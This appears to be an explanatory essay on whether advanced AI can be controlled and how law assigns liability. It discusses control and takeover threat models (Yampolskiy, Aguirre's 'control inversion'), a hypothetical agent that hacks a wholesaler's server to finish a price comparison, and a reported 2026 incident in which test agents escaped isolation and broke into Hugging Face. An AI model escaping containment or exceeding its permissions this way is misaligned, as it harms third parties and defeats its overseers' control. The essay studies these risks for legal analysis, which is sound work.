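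A time limit also weakens the result. The halting problem is unsolvable because there is no limit on how long a program may run before it halts. Anyone can find out whether a program halts within a million steps by running it for a million steps. Similarly, if a licence lasts for a year, the question is whether the system will cause harm during that year, and Turing's argument does not show that this is unanswerable. It may still be impossible to answer in practice, because nobody can simulate the whole world for a year.

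Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver to illustrate how hard such questions get. A busy beaver is the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before halting. When they published, nobody had settled the question for machines with five internal states. An online group of mostly amateur researchers settled it in 2024, with a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine beats the champion found in 1989. The six-state case is still open, and one six-state machine runs for more than 10^36534 steps before it halts. People can solve particular cases of an unsolvable general problem, but the cases soon become extremely difficult, and any modern AI system is vastly more complicated than a six-state machine.

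The journal version includes a concession missing from the 2016 preprint: programmers often accept approximate answers to unsolvable problems, so the best available harm-checker could have an error rate as small as one liked, but never zero.

### A checker that is allowed to refuse

A harm-checker can err by approving a harmful system or by refusing a harmless one. The theorem shows that no checker can avoid both errors for every possible program, but it does not show that a checker must sometimes approve a harmful one.

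Suppose a checker spends up to a month looking for a proof that a system is safe. If it finds one, it approves the system, and otherwise it refuses. It never has to work out whether the difficult systems are dangerous, because it refuses them all. It would also refuse the program in the impossibility proof if it could not establish within the month that the program's first part would run for ever.

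Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper, said in the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, that the result makes a containment algorithm "unusable", but this is true only of an algorithm that must give the right answer in every case. If no answer by the end of the month counts as a refusal, the algorithm is usable, though it might refuse more often than its users would like.

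Suppose companies submit 100 designs for AI systems, 90 harmless and 10 harmful, to a checker that approves only the designs it can prove are safe. If it can prove this for 30 of the harmless designs, it refuses the other 70, including 60 that would have done no harm. Under the opposite rule, the checker approves every design unless it can prove that the design is harmful. If it can prove this for 4 of the 10 harmful designs, it approves the other 6.

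| Rule (invented figures) | Designs approved | Harmful designs approved | Harmless designs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only what is proved safe | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Approve all but what is proved harmful | 96 | 6 | 0 |

The first rule refuses two-thirds of the harmless designs. That would be far too strict for kitchen appliances, but it might be reasonable for something that could kill everyone. The theorem shows that a checker of the first kind will always refuse some harmless programs, but it doesn't show how many.

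The zero in the table depends on the safety proof using an accurate mathematical description of the system and a complete written definition of harm. If the definition leaves out some kind of harm, or the description gets the hardware or the outside world wrong, an approved design could still be dangerous. This problem would exist without the theorem, and logic alone would not solve it.

### When the applicant has to prove safety

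Licensing law can work like the cautious checker if it puts the burden of proof on the applicant. An official who is unsure must then refuse the license, without having to show that the product is dangerous.

American drug law shows how much depends on what happens by default. Under a 1938 statute, a company could start selling a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, received an application for thalidomide. She had no proof that it was harmful, but she repeatedly told the company that its evidence of safety was inadequate, which restarted the clock each time. She was still holding up the application when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In 1962 Congress changed the default by requiring the agency's approval before a new drug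 could be sold.

But Kelsey was asking for evidence that a drug company could have obtained, whereas a developer may be unable to prove much about a modern AI system. In 2009, researchers in Australia announced a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. It had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took around 20 person-years. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody has a specification for what the model should do in every situation. If the law required a mathematical proof of safety, the cautious rule might approve none of the 100 designs, which would amount to a ban.

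That is not necessarily a reason to reject the rule. Lord Hunt's proposed moratorium would also last until scientists broadly agreed that the research could be done safely. But a legislature that passed such a rule should know that it would probably be a ban, and the companies would certainly point this out.

The alternative is to accept weaker evidence, such as good test results, and some risk of approving a harmful system. Self-improvement makes that risk add up, because evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each approval has an independent 1 percent chance of letting a dangerous version through. The chance of at least one mistake in 100 approvals is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 percent lowers it to about 10 percent. A regulator could also lower the overall risk by allowing fewer new versions.

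### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a broader argument that does not depend on a perfect checker. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car obeys literally and stops in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it has concluded that they would benefit from a workout.

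At each step, the car takes over more of the decision from the passenger. Yampolskiy argues that it is unsafe for humans to keep control, because they give foolish, contradictory and sometimes malicious orders. If the machine decides, people may be safer, but they are no longer in charge. He also considers merging humans with machines, but expects the human part to become a bottleneck and the combined system to eventually drop it. He concludes that no arrangement provides both control and safety.

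This conflict is real, but it is not an impossibility proof. *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, a post on LessWrong, makes a similar argument, and a reader objected that it considered two extremes and gave no reason why nothing in between could work. A taxi ride is an example of something in between. A passenger can tell the driver to stop but cannot make him do it on a motorway, where the law forbids it. Most people find this acceptable, even though they have neither complete control nor complete safety.

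Yampolskiy would reply that a taxi cannot wipe out humanity. He deliberately considers the worst case, a self-improving superintelligence, and holds that partial safety does not count as safety when human survival is at stake. This argument has some force, since the invented error rates above would be unacceptable if a single mistake would kill everyone. But it is about how much risk to accept, and it supports banning such a system at least as well as it supports giving up on law. The peer-reviewed version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), concludes that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled", which leaves open whether it can be partly controlled.

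Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* sets a similarly high standard. It defines complete control as being able to predict everything the system does and having it meet every safety requirement, and argues that such control is unattainable. No legal system has had that kind of control over people. Manuel Alfonseca made the comparison in an interview with Yuan (2021), when he asked whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. It isn't, and law has worked without complete control, partly because one person can usually do only limited damage.

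*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes control, which aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which often aims to detect them, correct them, or give people a reason to avoid repeating them. Much of law is oversight in this sense, and it can work without anyone predicting each failure. But the paper also holds that oversight can prevent a failure only if someone has control. Detection and repair are not much use when the first failure might leave no chance to recover.

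Yampolskiy's survey includes an argument from another writer that bears more directly on law. Even if somebody proved an AI system safe, the argument goes, someone else could extract the program, strip out its safeguards and release the altered copy so widely that nobody could recall it. Or a rival might independently build an equally capable system with no safeguards. The original proof would still be correct, but it would no longer protect anyone. A technical solution therefore has to be combined with some way of governing the people who might undo or ignore it, which is an argument for having law. But law would have to prevent the release, because punishing the culprit afterwards would not bring back the copies.

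The survey also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that even a proof of impossibility would help. Nobody wants to build an AI system that works against them, so such a proof would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build one.

### Aguirre's slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks that a superintelligence would take power away from whoever built it. In Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025), meaningful human control has five parts. People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why they could not do this with a superintelligence:

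- Control is a contest, and the humans would be up against something faster and better at strategy than they are.
- Even if the system wanted the right things, it would think so much faster and more deeply than its overseers that their control would mean little.
- Companies are racing one another and have commercial reasons to hand over more and more decisions, which undermines any safeguards they have.

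He illustrates the second with a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth the speed of her company. When she sleeps for eight hours, more than two weeks pass at the office. As Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes it in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025), the staff mean well but cannot wait for her, so they find ways to work around her until the company more or less runs itself. Clark found the analogy "quite persuasive".

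Speed would also matter to the law. At that ratio, the 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted before using a new model would give the people two weeks to think and the system nearly two years, unless the rule also required the company to switch the system off during the wait.

The chief executive could do something similar by insisting that nothing important happens without her signature. The company would then be much slower and would lose business to a rival whose chief executive approved fewer decisions personally. This is the third of Aguirre's reasons and the one law can best address, because a rule that binds both companies removes most of the disadvantage of obeying it. Law has no comparable answer to the other two. If a system could defeat any restraint, or if no one could understand its reasons, requiring a signature would achieve very little, because the executive would be signing whatever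 the company put in front of her.

*Control Inversion* is not a proof, and it accepts that formally verified systems might lead to a controllable superintelligence if people built them with extreme care and extended their abilities gradually. It adds that this would require reversing current priorities almost completely.

If Aguirre is right that a superintelligence would take power rather than give it to whoever built it, the usual case for racing is much weaker. The first country to build one would not keep its advantage for long, and winning the race would only have determined which country released it. A government that believed this would still fear a rival's superintelligence, but it would have little reason to want its own, so it would give up less by agreeing not to build one.

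*Control Inversion* does not recommend any policies, but Aguirre (2025), who thinks a superintelligence would be uncontrollable, still wants more law. In *How to not build AGI*, he calls for governments to prohibit a runaway to superintelligence. Like Miotti, he relies on the hardware being scarce and expensive, and he writes that this makes *not* building such a system easy in one sense. He also suggests building a speed limit into the chips, which would help the slow executive keep up.

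### Intelligence and physical power

All these arguments assume that a superintelligence could do a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, counters that superior intelligence does not bring unlimited physical power.

A superintelligence would run on chips that need electricity and cooling. To get more of them, it would have to wait for somebody to pay for and build factories and power stations. Thinking harder would not speed up some processes, such as a trial of a new medicine, which lasts as long as the patients take to respond. Prediction also has limits. Meteorologists believe that detailed weather forecasts more than about two weeks ahead are probably impossible, because small measurement errors keep growing. For a superintelligence to predict every attempt to limit it, as Chesterman worries it might, human politics would have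 to be much more predictable than the weather.

Turing's theorem also applies to a superintelligence, which could not build a perfect harm-checker either and so could not be certain of controlling every possible successor. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Yampolskiy quotes, points out that if humans have a control problem when they switch on an AI, the AI has one when it switches on something more powerful than itself. That might make a self-improving system hesitate to build a successor, although the same problem hasn't made people hesitate much.

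One reply is that a system does not need unlimited power to be dangerous. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a LessWrong essay on historical analogies for superintelligence, argues that an agent better than humans at planning, persuasion and coordination would gain enough leverage to take over crucial resources and institutions. Formal checks and balances might then make no practical difference. Dictators, for example, don't need to run power stations themselves because they can get other people to do it.

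History gives this reply some support, but less than it seems to. Many conquerors had better weapons, local allies or diseases to which the other side had no immunity, so it is hard to say how much of their success came from superior planning. The cleverest people don't usually end up running countries, either. But the differences in intelligence among humans are small compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence, and physical limits would constrain a system much less if it could persuade people to do things for it.

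The limits are therefore useful to law as long as people control the power stations, factories and bank accounts. A rule about who may hand these over to an AI system would apply to people, who can obey it. But each handover might be profitable, and harmless by itself. If people had handed over most of what a superintelligence needed, it would still need electricity but would no longer depend on them to supply it.

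## Whom does the law hold responsible when a machine acts on its own?

Law can bind the people around an AI system, but a court also needs a rule that connects a particular person or company to a particular harm. Most of the available rules are much older than AI. A hypothetical case shows how well they apply to it.

A chain of garden centres licenses an AI agent from a developer. The agent can plan and carry out tasks by itself. A manager asks it to compare the prices of flowerpots. One wholesaler, which has never dealt with the chain, keeps its price list behind a login. The agent finds a flaw in the wholesaler's server, breaks in, copies the list and corrupts the order database. The wholesaler spends $60,000 on repairs and loses $240,000 in sales. Nobody at the chain or the developer told the agent to do this, and nobody noticed until the wholesaler complained.

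The wholesaler cannot sue the agent, which has no money and is not a legal person. A legal person is a human or an entity, such as a company, that can hold legal rights and duties. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, quotes Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company."

### Risky agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended. If AI programs have no intentions, a company might escape those rules by giving a job to a program instead of a person. To prevent this, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes treating an AI program as an agent that acts for human beings, has no intentions of its own and creates risks for other people.

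Courts already have two ways to judge an act without knowing what the person was thinking. They can treat the person as having intended the act's natural consequences, or they can ignore intent and compare the person's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin would use both for AI, and would hold the people and companies that design, deploy and use it to the resulting standards. They call these people and companies the "real parties in interest", a legal term for whoever stands to gain or lose from a lawsuit.

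On their account, people can be responsible because a program was acting on their behalf, because they trained, designed or supervised it carelessly, or because they hosted a program that created foreseeable risks for others. Nobody should owe less care just because they used software instead of a person. If the garden chain would have been liable for a clerk who broke into the wholesaler's server, it should be no less liable for an AI agent that did the same.

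Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes requires proof of a person's actual state of mind. An American politician who sues for libel has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This rule protects some false statements, but without it people might be too frightened to criticise politicians. A program has no freedom of speech to lose and cannot be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection. Their argument is convincing when the penalty is damages, but less so when a human being could go to prison for what the program did.

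### Negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The wholesaler would have to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and did not take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused it a kind of injury the law recognises.

The agent's autonomy doesn't defeat such a claim, because someone can be careless before the agent acts. Perhaps the chain gave the agent unrestricted internet access when a list of approved websites would have been enough, or left it running unchecked all weekend. The developer may have skipped a test that would have revealed its tendency to break into things. According to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

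The wholesaler would have difficulty getting the evidence, because it knows what happened to its server but not how the developer trained the agent. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model does something closely resembling a crime or a deliberate wrong, the case should go to a jury even if the plaintiff has no further evidence of carelessness. American courts already allow something similar for products that malfunction. If a new bottle explodes in a waitress's hand, she may not have to show what went wrong at the bottling plant.

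The wholesaler might prove that both companies were careless and still not recover the $240,000, because American courts often refuse damages in negligence for purely financial loss and have disagreed about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer, as it would in a break-in.

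Even with these changes, the wholesaler would have to work out who did what. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* (Kim, 2023) argues that calling AI "autonomous" or "unpredictable" distracts lawyers from their main difficulty, which is that many people's decisions contribute to a single harm. The developer trained the model, the chain chose its permissions, and the wholesaler left a vulnerability in its server. Courts can divide damages among several careless parties, but only after finding out what each one did.

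### Defective products

A company that sells a product can be liable if the product has a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. Courts often judge a design by comparing its risks with the cost of making it safer. Under these rules, a machine's autonomy is a feature of the product. If a robotic lawnmower drives into a neighbour's greenhouse, the complaint is about how the mower steered itself, so its autonomy does not excuse the manufacturer.

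Ayres and Balkin apply this approach to chatbots that invent crimes and attribute them to real people. They think a court should compare the chatbot to a badly designed product instead of a careless journalist, since the chatbot was never going to check its sources. The wholesaler could similarly argue that a price-comparison agent that breaks into servers is defectively designed, and that the developer could have fixed the defect at reasonable cost.

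That argument requires the agent to be a product, and courts have traditionally been more willing to treat physical goods as products than software. They are becoming more willing to treat AI as one. But product liability usually covers injury to people and damage to other property, so the wholesaler would again have to argue that its data counts as property. Product liability also depends on somebody having sold or supplied the product. If the agent had escaped from a test inside the developer's offices, there might have been no sale.

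Ramakrishnan counts a developer's internal use of its own models among the gaps in product liability. This gap is serious for self-improving systems because a developer can spend months using a model to build its successor without selling either. Negligence law does not have this gap, because a company can be liable for carelessness with something it never intended to sell.

### Dangerous things that escape

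Strict liability means liability for harm without proof of carelessness or intent. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a Lancashire mill owner had hired competent contractors to build a reservoir. They failed to seal old mine shafts beneath it, and the water burst through and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords made him pay, on the principle that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to cause harm if it escapes keeps it there at his own risk.

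English judges have since narrowed the rule, which makes it harder for the wholesaler to use, even though an AI agent getting out of a company's systems sounds like a modern example of an escape. The rule applies only to exceptionally dangerous things that escape from land, and since 1994 the defendant must have been able to foresee the type of damage, though not the escape. A court would have to stretch the rule a long way to cover a price-comparison tool that sent commands over the internet.

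American law makes keepers of wild animals strictly liable, as English law does with tigers, and does the same to people who carry out abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, thinks strict liability should also apply to developing frontier AI. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* suggests that courts could extend the doctrine to training and deploying systems with "unpredictable and uncontrollable properties", or that state legislatures could instruct them to do so. This would be a big extension, since courts have not treated writing software as abnormally dangerous.

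The garden chain would probably escape this kind of liability. Businesses commonly compare prices, and the American rule mainly concerns physical harm from uncommon activities. A developer training a self-improving system fits the rule much better, because only a few companies do this and the danger might remain even if they took every reasonable precaution.

A defendant in a strict liability case would therefore not benefit from claiming that nobody could have controlled the system. In a negligence case, that claim might help show that the company did all it could. Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, it would help the plaintiff, who must show that the activity stays dangerous even when people are careful.

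Ramakrishnan nevertheless prefers negligence, partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to people other than the developer. A company that had to pay for every harm, but could not charge for every benefit, might hold back a useful model. This objection to strict liability is weaker if the harm might be enormous, though damages may be a poor remedy for a harm no company could pay for.

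### The employer's position

Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Autonomy does not prevent this liability, since employees make their own decisions.

An employer is often liable even when the employee disobeyed orders. In an English case of 1862, a London bus driver blocked a rival company's bus and overturned it. His employer had given him written orders not to obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because he was doing his job, however badly. An employer is usually not liable when an employee abandons the job to pursue some purpose of his own. The agent resembles the bus driver because it broke into the server to finish its price comparison.

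The wholesaler's problem is that an employer is liable for a wrong committed by someone else, and a program that is not a legal person cannot commit a wrong. A court would have to ask whether the break-in would have been a wrong if a human had done it, and treat the agent as having meant to break in. Ayres and Balkin want courts to do this. The garden chain would reply that the agent was a service supplied by the developer, not an employee, and that people are generally not liable for the wrongs of independent contractors.

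Lior (2024) argues in *Holding AI Accountable* that AI has not displaced any of these traditional doctrines, including *respondeat superior*. That seems right, but some of them would apply only if a judge were willing to extend them. Negligence needs the fewest changes, so the wholesaler would be wise to rely on it first.

### California's law against blaming the machine

In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about discounts for people travelling to a funeral. When he claimed the money back, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars.

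California has since passed a statute, AB 316, to rule out such arguments. It came into force in January 2026 and applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026) gives the full text, which is section 1714.46 of the code. The section expressly allows a defendant to present:

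- any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability;
- other evidence about the comparative fault of another person or entity.

In the flowerpot case, AB 316 would stop both companies from blaming the agent. The chain could still argue that no reasonable retailer would expect a price-comparison tool to attack a server. It could also argue comparative fault, meaning that part of the blame belongs to someone else, on the grounds that the developer had trained the tool badly and the wholesaler should have repaired the flaw.

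The ban is therefore narrower than it sounds. A company may not tell a California court that it isn't responsible because the AI caused the harm, but it may still argue that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do. Both arguments could rest on the same facts, and the permitted one is more likely to succeed.

Maggy Krell, the assemblywoman who introduced the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Supporters made more modest claims in the legislature's records. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cites no defendant who had won with the argument the bill forbids, and explains that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims. One supporting organisation wrote that the bill would not make those elements easier to prove.

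TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence defendants could still use, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). The change was sensible, because a developer needs to be able to show, for instance, that a customer had removed the safeguards. But it left the dispute over foreseeability to the courts.

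### Is an opaque machine an excuse?

Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected that kind of harm. The result depends largely on how broadly a judge describes the kind. Hardly anyone would expect an agent looking for flowerpots to exploit a particular flaw in a wholesaler's server, but a reasonable developer might well expect an agent with internet access to enter some computer without permission.

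Long before AI, judges had trouble deciding which accidents were foreseeable. In 1963, the House of Lords considered the case of an eight-year-old boy who had knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole in Edinburgh. The lamp caused an explosion that nobody could reasonably have predicted, and he was badly burned. He won, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them. Around the same time, a factory worker lost his case after a cover fell into a vat of hot liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and injured him. The Court of Appeal thought that a splash was foreseeable but the chemical eruption was not. It is hard to say exactly why the boy's accident counted as a foreseeable kind and the worker's did not.

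AI developers can also argue that even they do not know how their systems reach decisions. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, replies that this opacity results from what he calls abstraction choices, in which developers choose accuracy and efficiency over making systems that people can understand and predict. He thinks it would be unfair to let them use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

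Abungu would make the biggest change at the duty stage, where a judge decides whether the defendant owed any care to someone in the plaintiff's position. If not, the case may never reach a jury. In some American states, the decision depends heavily on whether the harm was foreseeable. Abungu wants courts in those states to accept broad categories of foreseeable harm, such as injuries caused by an autonomous agent that was misaligned, malfunctioned or fell into the wrong hands. A plaintiff would still have to prove carelessness and a close enough connection between it and the injury.

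Other scholars have reached similar conclusions by different routes. According to Abungu, Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm surprised them. Maarten Herbosch thinks negligence law needs only targeted refinements. In *AI Tort Liability* (2025), MacKenzie, a retired American judge, thinks that principles courts have used for more than a century can already deal with autonomous AI.

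Abungu's argument is weakest where it suggests that developers could have chosen a transparent design. A hospital may be able to choose a simpler program to schedule operations, but nobody knows how to build a general-purpose agent that is as capable as today's best and whose reasoning people can fully follow. The developer of a general-purpose agent could realistically make it less capable, restrict what it can do, or not build it.

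But these are still choices, which is enough to answer the developer's argument. A company that releases a system knowing it cannot predict the system's behaviour can at least foresee that the system will sometimes do something unexpected. This does not make the company liable every time that happens, since it may have restricted the system so well that a reasonable person would have thought the remaining risk acceptable.

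Taken too far, the argument would turn negligence into strict liability, because every harm would be foreseeable and every developer would be to blame for having built the system. Abungu avoids this by leaving carelessness and causation to be decided on the facts of each case. He also limits his proposal to personal injury, so the wholesaler could not rely on it. The proposal would apply if the agent had instead broken into a hospital's computer and a patient had died because her operation disappeared from the schedule.

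In *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, Waltermann (2021) argues that there is a real accountability gap. Many existing rules require the human to have had some control, to have been able to foresee the harm or to have done something wrong. As AI systems act more independently, they will more often cause harm for which nobody meets those conditions. But she also argues that legal responsibility is a human invention, so lawmakers can construct it in other ways. On that view, the gap is a reason to change the rules.

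Part of this gap will close with experience anyway. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) observes that the next company in this position may find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen such an intrusion. The garden chain would also find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen what its system did in 2027 than in 2024.

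A self-improving system could keep behaving in new and unexpected ways, though, and its developer would be best placed to look for them. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from looking, or from publishing what they find. The wholesaler's lawyers, for example, could use an internal report that a model tends to break into servers as evidence against its developer. He concludes that lawsuits are not enough, and that government bodies or independent experts need the power to make sure developers investigate the risks in advance.

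### Crimes that require a guilty mind

If a clerk at the garden chain had knowingly broken into the wholesaler's server, that would have been a crime. Alston & Bird (2026), an American law firm, makes the same point about agents that exceed their instructions, and adds that the legal question is more complicated when no human made the decision. Offences under the main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, mostly depend on what a human knew or intended.

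| Conduct | State of mind required | Difficulty in the flowerpot case |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a computer without authority and obtaining information | Intentional access | No human meant to enter the wholesaler's server |
| Entering a computer to commit fraud | Intent to defraud | No human planned a fraud |
| Sending code that causes damage | Knowing transmission and intentional damage | No human sent the code or wanted the damage |
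| Entering a computer and damaging it | Intentional access and reckless damage | Recklessness about the damage is not enough without intentional access |

The last offence gives the prosecution its best chance. Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company might be reckless if it disabled a powerful model's safeguards and tested it in an environment connected to outside networks. The garden chain did neither. Even against a company that did both, the prosecution would have to show that someone intentionally accessed the victim's computer, because the provision applies recklessness only to the damage.

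Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, find some support in older cases for holding people and companies responsible for what their software does. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-replicating program that spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. Thirty years later, a federal court in Georgia allowed a claim that Porsche's remote software update had damaged a car's system to proceed.

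The Morris and Porsche cases show that a person can be responsible for damage that a program does later. But Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to the car. Neither case involved a program that chose a victim nobody had thought of, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent in such a case.

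The statute also lets victims sue, but only for damage or loss resulting from a violation, so the wholesaler would face the same problem. The statute expressly excludes claims for negligent software design. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise prosecutions of people who use AI to break into computers. The executive order may lead to more prosecutions, but it cannot remove the intent requirement from an offence that Congress defined.

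Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar gap. Its basic hacking offence requires a person to intend to gain access to a program or data. The law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that this covers a company whose agent broke out of a test, and raises the possibility of a new offence for carelessly or recklessly releasing a system that can do serious damage.

Some scholars would instead adapt the idea of intention. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would use a legal fiction about the system's agency to trace blame to humans. Ayres and Balkin go furthest and would judge the people who designed or used an AI program by whether they had acted reasonably, even for offences that require purpose, knowledge or recklessness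 from a human.

Applying an objective standard is fair enough for damages, but in criminal cases it would mean convicting people of deliberate hacking when they had only been careless. Ayres and Balkin justify objective standards by pointing out that a program has no liberty to protect, but this reasoning doesn't extend to a human defendant, who does.

A separate offence of careless release would be more honest, and lawmakers have made carelessness a crime before. Under the federal Clean Water Act, prosecutors won a conviction against a railway construction manager in Alaska who was off duty when a contractor punctured a pipeline and oil spilled into the Skagway River. Congress had made it a crime to pollute negligently, so prosecutors did not have to claim that he meant to do it.

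### The officer who was powerless

Prosecutors can also hold executives responsible for certain offences by their companies. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. Federal inspectors found rats and mice in the Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and warned him by letter. They found more evidence of rodents when they returned in March 1972.

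Park said he had assigned the cleaning to dependable subordinates and did not see what more he could have done. But he had received a similar warning about the Philadelphia warehouse in 1970, and mostly the same people ran sanitation at both warehouses. A jury convicted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. He was fined $50 for each of five offences, each of which carried up to a year in prison.

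The prosecution only had to prove that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. It did not have to prove that he knew about the rodents or had done anything to attract them. The court thought that the public could expect this much vigilance from people who "voluntarily assume" authority in businesses that affect its health. The dissenting judges complained that the trial judge had never properly explained what "responsible" meant, and so had in effect told the jury to find Park guilty if it concluded that he was guilty.

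The majority allowed an executive to argue in his defence that he had been "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation, because the statute did not require anything "objectively impossible". Once he produced some evidence of this, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. This defence is the closest equivalent in legal doctrine to the claim that an AI system is beyond control.

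Courts have not made this an easy defence. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Starr* (1976), Starr, an executive, blamed a mouse infestation on a farmer who had ploughed the field next door and a janitor who had ignored orders to clean up. The appeals court said that anyone with a minimum of foresight would expect mice to flee a ploughed field. It also held that executives have a duty "to anticipate and counteract the shortcomings" of the people they delegate to. Nearly a month had gone by without Starr checking whether the janitor had done the work.

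Suppose a legislature made companies criminally liable in the same way for break-ins by their AI agents. The chief executive of the garden chain might say that the attack was over in 40 seconds and that no human could have stopped it. Following *Starr*, a prosecutor would reply that the company could have restricted the agent's access or tested it on a closed network beforehand. If an executive must allow for a disobedient janitor, she should probably also allow for an agent that ignores its limits.

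The same reasoning applies to an executive who approves the training of a system that nobody can control. She may be powerless once it is running, but she could have prevented the harm by refusing approval. Criminal law has also dealt with similar cases outside business. In 1956, New York's highest court held that prosecutors could charge a driver whose car had killed four children while he was having an epileptic seizure. He couldn't control the car during the seizure, but he had chosen to drive knowing that he was prone to them.

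No court has applied *Park* to a runaway AI system, but a person who knowingly created the danger should not be able to use the defence. The defence would make more sense for an executive who joined the company after the system had escaped, or for an engineer who had warned against the project and had no authority to stop it. An executive who had approved the training after a careful and apparently convincing safety assessment would be a harder case. She might still fall short of the highest standard of foresight, but she could argue that it was objectively impossible to prevent a danger nobody could have detected.

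A prosecutor would struggle to bring any of these cases now. As Schwee (2021) notes, courts generally limit the doctrine to regulatory offences that protect public welfare and do not require proof of a guilty mind, which rules out most computer crimes. But legislatures can extend it. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon notes that the federal clean air and clean water statutes expressly include "any responsible corporate officer" among those who can commit a crime. A statute on dangerous AI could use the same words if it also specified what the officer had to prevent.

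## What have courts been asked to do about AI agents that acted without instruction?

A real break-in in July 2026, much larger than the one in the invented flowerpot case, led to court cases. By early December, state attorneys general and nonprofits had asked judges for remedies ranging from better monitoring to a halt on new models. No court seems to have decided yet whether a developer is liable when its agents attack someone without instructions.

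### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, according to City & State PA (2026). They ran as many separate agents in an environment that OpenAI believed it had isolated. Hundreds of the agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do it, and the company says it did not know at the time.

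Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report that August. It announced this on 21 July.

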